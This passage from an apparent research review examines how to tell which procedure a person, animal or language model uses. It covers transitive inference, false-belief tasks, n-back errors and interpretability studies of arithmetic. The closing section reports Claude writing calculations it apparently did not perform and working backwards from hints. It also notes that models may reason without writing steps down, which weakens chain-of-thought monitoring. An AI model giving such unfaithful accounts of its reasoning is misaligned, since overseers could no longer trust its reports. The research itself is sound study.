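At the other extreme, the model could have a separate number for every pair, which would make it a lookup table with no answer for B against D. Cheng and Lippl show that a wide range of networks combine the two approaches. The part that stores pairs helps only with pairs from training, so the answer to any new pair depends entirely on the difference in ranks. On a scale where 0 means only ranks and 1 means only pairs, networks with one hidden layer typically fall between 0 and 0.3.

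The theory makes the dispute about animals less sharp because ordinary trial-and-error learning can produce an ordered line. Evidence that an animal has such a line therefore does not show that it learned the order in a more sophisticated way. A distance effect, in which animals do better on pairs further apart in the order, distinguishes comparing positions from chaining, but it does not show whether the line came from simple training or from thinking about the order.

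The theory also suggests a diagnostic test in which a subject learns that C beats D, D beats E and E beats C, as in rock-paper-scissors. No three positions on a line fit these facts, so a system that stores only positions must get at least one wrong. People and animals can both learn such loops, so they must be able to store something besides positions.

Cheng and Lippl put a loop of this kind, made up of C, D and E, inside a longer series, with A and B ranked above it and F and G below. They then tested whether a model could learn the loop and still infer that B beats F. A model that uses only ranks correctly infers that B beats F but cannot learn the loop, because it gives C, D and E equal ranks. A model that uses only pairs learns the loop but cannot compare B with F. Models that combine ranks and pairs can do both, but some memorize the loop and then get new pairs wrong. The language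 models that Cheng and Lippl trained on similar orders usually generalized correctly but also made the kinds of systematic errors the theory predicts.

### Both distance effects in people

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, predicted that the same person would use both procedures. Comparing positions, which they call the geometric strategy, is quick but requires a familiar order. Chaining, which they call the algebraic strategy, takes longer but works for premises that a person has only just read.

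In the first experiment, 40 people learned which of seven pictured objects some aliens preferred. During the 100 training trials, people usually saw clues about neighbouring pairs, and every question was about neighbours. They then answered questions about the familiar objects with the clues hidden in one test, and about new objects with the clues visible in another.

With familiar objects, people were more accurate when the two were further apart, and they took about two or three seconds whatever the distance. With new objects, accuracy fell with distance, and the typical response time rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the two ends.

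Only 22 of the 40 people individually showed both effects on accuracy, though 39 took longer on distant pairs of new objects. The end items may also have contributed to the effect for familiar objects, because the last object had never been the right choice during training and people did well on every pair that included it.

A second experiment avoided this problem by never asking about the ends of the ranking. Each question gave, in scrambled order, eight statements that together ranked nine animals by weight, and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. For 49 people, the statements were true. For another 50, the ranking was shuffled, so a dog might outweigh a horse. Accuracy rose with the distance between the two animals in the ranking when the statements were true, and fell with distance when the ranking was shuffled. The median person took 1.9 seconds per question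 with true statements and 10.3 seconds with the shuffled ranking.

Nobody can read and link eight statements in 1.9 seconds, so most people who saw true statements must have answered from what they already knew about animals, even though the question told them to use the statements. A pass on such a question is therefore no evidence that someone reasoned from the premises. Many benchmark items have the same weakness because their premises are true.

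Prior knowledge also affected the people who saw shuffled statements. For animals two or more places apart, they answered 83–87% of questions correctly when the shuffled order matched reality, but only 56–61% when it did not. They may have tried to chain the statements and relied on what they already knew when they lost track. Some may not have chained them at all, as both groups included fast and slow responders.

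Russin and colleagues also cite a drug study that suggests the two strategies compete. In 2006, Frank and colleagues gave people midazolam, which temporarily impairs conscious memory, before they learned an order. These people later did better on new pairs than people who had not taken the drug. One explanation is that trying to remember and reason about individual pairs interferes with learning the order gradually. The study had only 11 people per group, so it needs repeating.

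### Networks that store, copy or chain

Neural networks allow a stricter test of whether distance effects reveal a procedure, because researchers can control what the networks learn. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to order seven images of handwritten characters. All the training questions were about neighbours in the order, so a network could answer them perfectly without learning anything about the other pairs.

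When the order stayed the same throughout training, the networks inferred the order of new pairs and did better when the items were further apart. They had stored the order in their weights, as the theory predicts. Other networks received a new order each time, with all the neighbouring pairs and their answers listed before the question. These networks did very well on neighbouring pairs but were at chance on other pairs, unless a pair included an end item. They had learned to find the matching pair in the list and copy its answer.

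Geerts and colleagues got a different result by changing the training. When the training questions also included non-neighbouring pairs, the networks learned to infer the order from the list but showed no distance effect. When the networks were first trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers, they inferred the order and did better on distant pairs. A system can therefore pass without showing either distance effect, in which case accuracy by distance does little to identify its procedure.

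Russin and colleagues trained ten small transformers on many different orders to chain premises, writing out the relevant ones one at a time before answering. Each network then learned one fixed order of seven items without writing out any steps. The networks did better on more distant pairs from the fixed order but worse on more distant pairs from new orders, where they also needed more written steps.

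Russin and colleagues taught these networks to chain, so the results are not evidence that transformers learn chaining without being taught. The networks are useful for checking the test itself, because the researchers knew which procedure each one had learned and could see whether the expected pattern appeared. It did for three of the four versions of chaining they tried. In the fourth, the network wrote down each conclusion as it went ("A beats C, A beats D") instead of copying the premises, and it needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs. A missing or reversed effect therefore does not rule out chaining.

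The balance between the strategies also depended on the training. When a few orders made up most of the training, networks did well on familiar orders and poorly on new ones. When training used 100 orders equally often, the reverse happened. Networks trained between these extremes did well on both.

### Distance effects in language models

Russin and colleagues then tested 22 openly available language models. For familiar orders, they asked about real quantities such as the populations of countries, without giving premises. For new orders, they listed the relative heights of people with common names. The models first had to answer "true" or "false" immediately.

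On familiar orders, accuracy was higher for items six places apart than for items one place apart in 82 of 110 combinations of model and topic. On new orders, accuracy was lower at six places than at one in 15 of the 22 models. People show the same opposite effects, although a sizeable minority of models did not fit this pattern.

Accuracy on new orders could also decline with distance if the model were only copying. When two people are neighbours, the text already contains the answer, so a model that could only copy would be accurate at one place apart and guess at six. Pairs two to six places apart are better for distinguishing copying from chaining. A model that only copies would score at chance on all of them, while a chaining model's accuracy would fall gradually with distance.

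The models' written reasoning gives better evidence. Russin and colleagues let the models reason before answering and measured how many tokens each model needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy. For new orders, 15 of the 17 models they could compare at both distances needed more tokens for pairs six places apart than for pairs one place apart. For familiar orders, the number of tokens usually fell with distance. Copying would not explain why distant pairs in new orders need more reasoning.

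The models were also less accurate in 81 of the 110 combinations when the premises reversed the real order than when they matched it. Longer reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed orders in 98 combinations. A model may therefore answer the same question from memory when it responds immediately, but from the premises when it reasons longer.

Geerts and colleagues tried to influence the strategy directly by telling seven language models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle. The models could answer only yes or no. All but the smallest did better with the number line, especially when the premises contradicted common knowledge. The result fits the idea that a line helps, but the circle is also a misleading hint, since an order that wraps around has no largest item, and it may have caused part of the difference by lowering scores.

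### Lessons from animal research

In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Investigators found that he was responding to small, unintended movements by his owner. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the case to argue that people who test language models should borrow methods from research on animals. They propose five principles:

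- Design control conditions as if trying to prove yourself wrong. Chimpanzees in one study chose the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules instead of the idea of matching.
- Vary the materials. Pigeons in a similar task memorized the answers when there were few pictures, but switched to a general rule when there were hundreds.
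- Study the kinds of failure as well as the number.
- Keep claims about behaviour apart from claims about mechanism. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practise on, and researchers call this "functional teaching" because they do not know whether the adults understand what the pups need to learn.
- Give the subject a fair chance. An animal may fail because it is afraid or cannot see the stimulus well, and a language model may fail because of the wording of a prompt.

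For both the pigeons and the networks that Russin and colleagues trained, a small, repetitive set of problems favoured storing answers, while a varied set favoured a procedure that works on new problems.

Rane and colleagues applied the principles to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In most of the tests, the prompt listed the relations between neighbouring items and asked about every pair. The draft that they submitted for review gives these results:

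| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A against C, or B against D, in a short series | 100% |
| Seven animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings of characters | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Seven words, learned by trial and error | 40% |

The drop from 97% to 78% shows that GPT-4o's knowledge of animals affected its answers, as people's knowledge did in the experiment by Russin and colleagues. The random strings are a useful control because the model has no knowledge of their order to help or hinder it. GPT-4o scored 92% on them, so it could infer an unfamiliar order from premises most of the time.

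The last test copied the method used with animals. GPT-4o chose between two words at a time and received only "correct" or "incorrect" as feedback. It learned each pair within three to five trials and completed 60 trials in total. It then did no better than chance on new pairs that excluded the words at either end of the order. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference.

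The result does not fully support that conclusion. GPT-4o was not told that the words have an order, and as Phillips notes about animals, a set of rewarded choices need not imply one. GPT-4o may have treated the six pairs as six unrelated facts, and the small transformers that learned to copy answers from a list did exactly this. A simple follow-up is to tell the model that the words have a fixed order. If it then passed, that would show it can use an order but had not assumed there was one.

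GPT-4o also did better on distant pairs when the prompt contained the premises, the opposite of what Russin and colleagues found for most models. The choice of pairs may explain the disagreement. Rane and colleagues tested every pair, including those with an end item, and all pairs five or six places apart include one. Russin and colleagues excluded end items. A comparison using the same model and the same pairs would resolve the disagreement.

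### False beliefs

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want, raise the same problem. In the false-belief task, a character misses an important event and the test-taker must predict what the character will do. Sally, from the test described earlier, will look for her marble in the basket because she did not see Anne move it to the box. A child who answers "in the box" is reporting where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

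The Sally-Anne task is a good diagnostic item for young children because it separates those who track Sally's belief from those who report where the object really is. A language model might instead give the familiar answer without tracking what anyone saw, because the story appears in many textbooks and articles.

In 2023, Kosinski reported that some GPT models could pass many false-belief stories. Rane and colleagues suggest calling such a result "functional theory of mind", as with the meerkats' teaching, until there is better evidence about how the models do it. Also in 2023, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* changed the stories in small ways that reverse or remove the reason for the usual answer.

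In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. Sam reads the label, so Sam should believe that the bag contains chocolate. Ullman's altered versions included one in which the bag is transparent and one in which Sam cannot read.

| Version | Answer from tracking what Sam knows | Answer from the familiar story |
|---|---|---|
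| Opaque bag, Sam reads the label | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Transparent bag | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| Opaque bag, Sam cannot read | No reason to expect chocolate | Chocolate |

GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate" when the bag was transparent. This is strong evidence that its correct answer to the original story did not come from reliably working out what Sam could see. The model could still track beliefs in some stories and fall back on a familiar pattern in others.

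The altered story also adds an auxiliary demand, because the solver must realize that people can see through a transparent bag. This makes a failure weaker evidence. A researcher can check this step separately by asking whether Sam can see the popcorn. If the model answers "no", it has misunderstood the bag, and its answer about Sam's belief may follow sensibly from that mistake. If it answers "yes" but still predicts that Sam expects chocolate, it has failed to connect what Sam sees with what Sam believes.

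Passing an altered item is good evidence only while the alteration is new. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so later models may have learned them along with the originals. For the same reason, reasoning models' higher scores on Zhou and colleagues' items about other minds could come from tracking beliefs or from training on more stories. New alterations would be more informative, particularly alongside harmless edits like those Luo and colleagues used.

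### Remembering the wrong thing

A system can also fail because it is doing a different task correctly. In the n-back test of working memory, a person sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. People find the test harder as *n* increases because they must keep more letters in mind and update them constantly. GPT-3.5 also did worse as *n* increased, which Gong and colleagues interpreted as a limit on working memory similar to the human one.

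Hu and Lewis questioned this interpretation in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* They examined the errors of several openly available models and found that the weaker ones often responded as if *n* were a different number. Suppose the letters are K, M, T, K, T, M, T, T and the task is 3-back. From the fourth letter onward, the correct answers are:

| Letter | K | T | M | T | T |
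|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match 3 places earlier? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Match 2 places earlier? | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A system that performs 2-back perfectly gets only one of these five answers right, a score of 20%. A system that had forgotten the letters would have to guess, and would be right about half the time. A score well below chance, with "yes" in exactly the places where 2-back requires it, suggests that the system is performing the wrong task. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude instead that it has a terrible memory.

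The same errors could still come from limited memory. A person who can hold only two letters might compare each new letter with the oldest one they remember, and so do 2-back instead. This explanation is less plausible for a language model when all the earlier letters remain in the text it is reading. The model is more likely to have misunderstood the instruction or to stop following it as the sequence gets longer. Repeating the instruction before each letter would help distinguish these two causes, because it would keep a model from drifting away from the task but would not correct an initial misunderstanding.

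## Evidence about the internal computation

Researchers can use behaviour to tell two mechanisms apart only if the mechanisms differ in their answers, errors or response times. With AI systems, they have another source of evidence, because they can record and change any number the network computes.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called its activity, and each layer computes new lists from earlier ones. Researchers often read information from this activity by training a probe, a small program that uses it to predict something about the input or the answer. If a probe can predict whether a sum needs a carry, the activity contains that information.

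Even if a probe can decode information from a network, the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

A stronger method is to change part of the model's internal activity and see whether the answer changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found internal features that stood for Texas. When they suppressed these and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model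 that had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin would not have done this. The model also had such a direct link, so it was using two mechanisms at once.

The simplest way to test whether a task needs part of a network is to set that part's activity to zero, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that this can mislead. A network's activity is rarely zero, so the later layers may receive input unlike any in training. This disruption can lower accuracy even if the task does not need the missing part. Replacing the part's activity with activity from the same network's response to another question avoids this problem.

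### Two ways to add on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add in this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. They found that networks with perfect scores could use different procedures. Two of these procedures begin by placing the numbers around a circle:

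- The clock procedure adds angles. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The total is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.
- The pizza procedure finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, this point lies inside the circle in the direction of 7. The midpoints of all pairs that make 2 lie on the line through 1 and 7, and every other answer has its own line. The network gets the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls, as if it had cut the circle into thin slices.

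The pizza procedure has a weakness. Its score for the correct answer shrinks as the midpoint gets closer to the centre, where all the lines cross. The clock procedure's score stays the same:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Hours between the numbers | Clock's score for the answer | Pizza's score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 = 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
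| 10 + 4 = 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The numbers 1 and 7, which add up to 8, have the same midpoint, so a pizza network cannot distinguish the two sums using one circle. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle is closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network scored 91.4% and a clock network scored 100%.

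The procedure a network used depended on its design. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the clock, and those with fixed attention tended to use the pizza. But only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was smaller in deeper networks. Many networks therefore solved the task in some other way.

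Later researchers disputed whether the clock and the pizza are really two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined two of the original networks, one of each kind, and trained hundreds more. In both original networks, the input to the first layer of neurons formed the flat disc expected from the pizza algorithm. The researchers concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more abstract algorithm that covers both kinds of network, although they differ in detail.

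When Zhong and colleagues removed circles from the original networks, the pizza network failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers, whereas the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Whether the two networks use the same algorithm may therefore depend on how detailed the description is.

### How language models add

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and followed how the features active on this question influenced one another. Two paths ran in parallel:

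- One estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other found the last digit. Features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. This method differs from both column addition and a table of complete sums, although the second path uses a memorized table of single-digit sums. It should also produce different errors. If the estimate were below 90, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, so the answer would be exactly ten too low. This could happen whether or not the sum has a carry.

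An intervention provided evidence for the last-digit path. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the tracing showed no sign of that method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it internally.

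*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a more scattered mechanism in four openly available models, including Llama 3 8B. About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the correct answers, and most of these neurons followed a narrow rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another may respond because the first number is even. Each adds a little to the model's score for 158, and together they make it the top answer. This fits the finding about Claude, whose features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" are similar rules.

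Nikankin and colleagues then disabled all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and generally fell less on others. In a separate test, disabling neurons whose rules matched a single problem did far more harm than disabling the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. General disruption is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole effect.

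The number of rules that apply to a problem did not explain which problems were hard for Llama 3 8B. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A researcher could not have predicted this by counting carries or listing the applicable rules.

### Newer work on addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more general addition step in Llama 3.1 8B. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to make 14, then converts 14 to February. Although it stores the months in a circle, it doesn't use the clock procedure of moving around that circle. The same 28 neurons in one layer help to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

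They tested this by copying activity from the month question into an ordinary addition problem. If the model had already worked out the month, the copied activity should have produced the answer February or 2. Instead, the model gave the full sum (14 in this example) in more than 60% of cases, including some in which it added an extra hundred, and it never gave a month.

The method also showed where errors arose. The model answered some questions incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied its activity on these questions into an addition problem, it gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, which the wrong answer alone could not have shown.

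A language model normally writes the leftmost digit of an answer first, so in longer sums it must anticipate carries from columns whose digits it has not yet written. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They proposed that the model estimates a continuous quantity whose whole-number part serves as the carry.

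To write the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the model needs the carry from the columns to the right. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, which in hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate of this sum has a random error, it is most likely to get the carry wrong when the true value is close to a whole number. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate would almost never reach 2 if the true value were 1.51, but it would do so 31% of the time if the true value were 1.95.

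The model's errors followed this pattern and were often off by one in a single digit. The difficulty variable is therefore the distance from a whole number, and two sums with the same number of carries can differ greatly in difficulty. Most of the support for this account comes from reading the model's activity, which is weaker evidence about mechanism than changing that activity. When the model wrote a wrong digit, Wen and colleagues could often read the correct one from its activity, and they used this information to correct some errors.

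A pattern that is easy to detect in models' internal activity can affect one model's answers and barely affect another's. *Arithmetic in the Wild* and earlier studies found that Llama represents numbers on several circles, one of which has ten positions and so tracks the last digit. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) tested whether changing positions on such circles would make a model give a chosen number. This worked in 52% of interventions on Llama 3.1 8B but in only about 5%, close to chance, on Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model. Gemma's activity also contained the circles, but much of what determined its answer was elsewhere.

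### An incoherent street map

A system may also need to track something that never appears in its answers, such as its position in a city. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. They used only the models' answers to test the models' internal map of the city.

The task model is a finite automaton, the kind of machine described earlier that keeps track of a limited number of states. Each intersection is a state, and each turn leads to another state. This gives two tests:

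- If two routes end at the same intersection, the model should allow the same continuations after both. On a regular grid, one block east and one block north leads to the same corner as one block north and one block east.
- If two routes end at different intersections, the model should allow some continuation after one route that it rules out after the other.

Checking only the next turn is much less demanding, because many intersections allow the same turns and a model that confuses two of them can still choose a legal turn. The taxi models' next turns were almost always legal, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activity. Yet the models often failed the two tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some with physically impossible directions.

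The problem appeared when the researchers forced detours, sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one and having it continue from there. For a model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds. A model trained on random wandering did much better, probably because its training data included many more unusual positions. Similarly, the 15-puzzle model described earlier failed on starting positions missing from its training data.

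In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other colleagues trained a model to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. These results show that accurate next-step predictions are weak evidence of a coherent map. The models were small and trained for one purpose, so the results don't establish that leading language models have incoherent maps.

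### Disabling parts of a model

Tracing a single short prompt takes a person a few hours, according to Anthropic, so nobody can trace a whole benchmark this way. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried a coarser method on three openly available models with seven or eight billion parameters. They listed ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For each ability, they estimated which weights mattered most for answering its questions, set the top 1.024% in certain layers to zero, and tested the altered model on ten benchmarks.

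The score for an ability is the accuracy lost as a share of the model's original advantage over guessing. If a model falls from 75% to 70% on questions with four options, it loses 5 of its 50 points above chance, so the score is 0.10. Some results for Llama 3.1 8B do not match what the benchmarks' names or subjects suggest:

| Benchmark | Ability one would expect to matter | Its score | Ability with the highest score |
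|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 |
| LogiQA (logic) | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | Commonsense and temporal reasoning, both 0.033 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | Spatial reasoning, 0.094 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks test mixtures of abilities and that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to which abilities it tests. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by rating the items. Programming benchmarks had some of the highest scores, up to 0.33 on HumanEval. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that programming needs many abilities, but the scores may also be high because one wrong character can make a program fail.

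The table could equally mean that the disabled weights do not match their labels, because factual questions seem unlikely to depend more on spatial reasoning than on knowledge. All ten sets of questions have the same format, so the weights that matter for spatial questions may also help the model read any question and choose an answer. Ten human experts matched sample questions to the intended abilities 92% of the time, which supports the labels on the questions but not those on the weights.

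Setting weights to zero also risks the general disruption that Hanna and colleagues describe. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights would be a useful control, but neither of the two checks that Kim and colleagues present as validation includes it. Their figures are also inconsistent. They report that disabling the weights for contextual recall lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 17.9% to 12.0%, which gives a score of 0.33 by their formula, but they list 0.09. The profiles are therefore weak evidence of which abilities a benchmark requires.

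### Several explanations for one network

The results of even careful interventions may fit more than one explanation. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that can do a task when they disable everything else. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites several studies in which different circuits could produce the same behaviour. Finding one working circuit therefore does not show that it is the only one, or that the network normally relies on it alone.

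Hanna and colleagues found a related problem when they compared circuits for ten language tasks in five models. The circuits for different grammar and word-form tasks shared few parts, yet they could perform one another's tasks better than tasks that needed reasoning or factual knowledge. Comparing only the parts would not have revealed this similarity. Conversely, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how those representations function.

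Interventions can still rule out explanations. The activity that Feucht and colleagues copied in Llama 3.1 8B produced the number 14, which would not have happened if the model found months only by moving around a circle of 12. Anderson accepted that researchers could use knowledge of the brain to choose between theories that they cannot distinguish by behaviour, and interventions provide this kind of knowledge about networks.

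It is less clear how far the findings extend, because most of these studies used small models and short questions that the model answered immediately. Lindsey and colleagues examined a commercial model, but their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. If orderly mechanisms are easier to trace, the published examples will make models look more orderly than they are.

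### Written reasoning

A chain of thought is much easier to read than internal activity, but it is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal features that matched the intermediate step Claude had written. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted answer. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so Claude may have done the missing calculation undetected. The backward reasoning, however, is direct evidence that written steps can be misleading.

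Models can also leave steps out. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Models with better pretraining may therefore write down less of their reasoning. This makes the number of reasoning tokens harder to interpret as a measure of difficulty. A model that writes less on a harder item may have given up or started to guess, as Petty and colleagues suspected, but a newer model may have done more of the reasoning internally.
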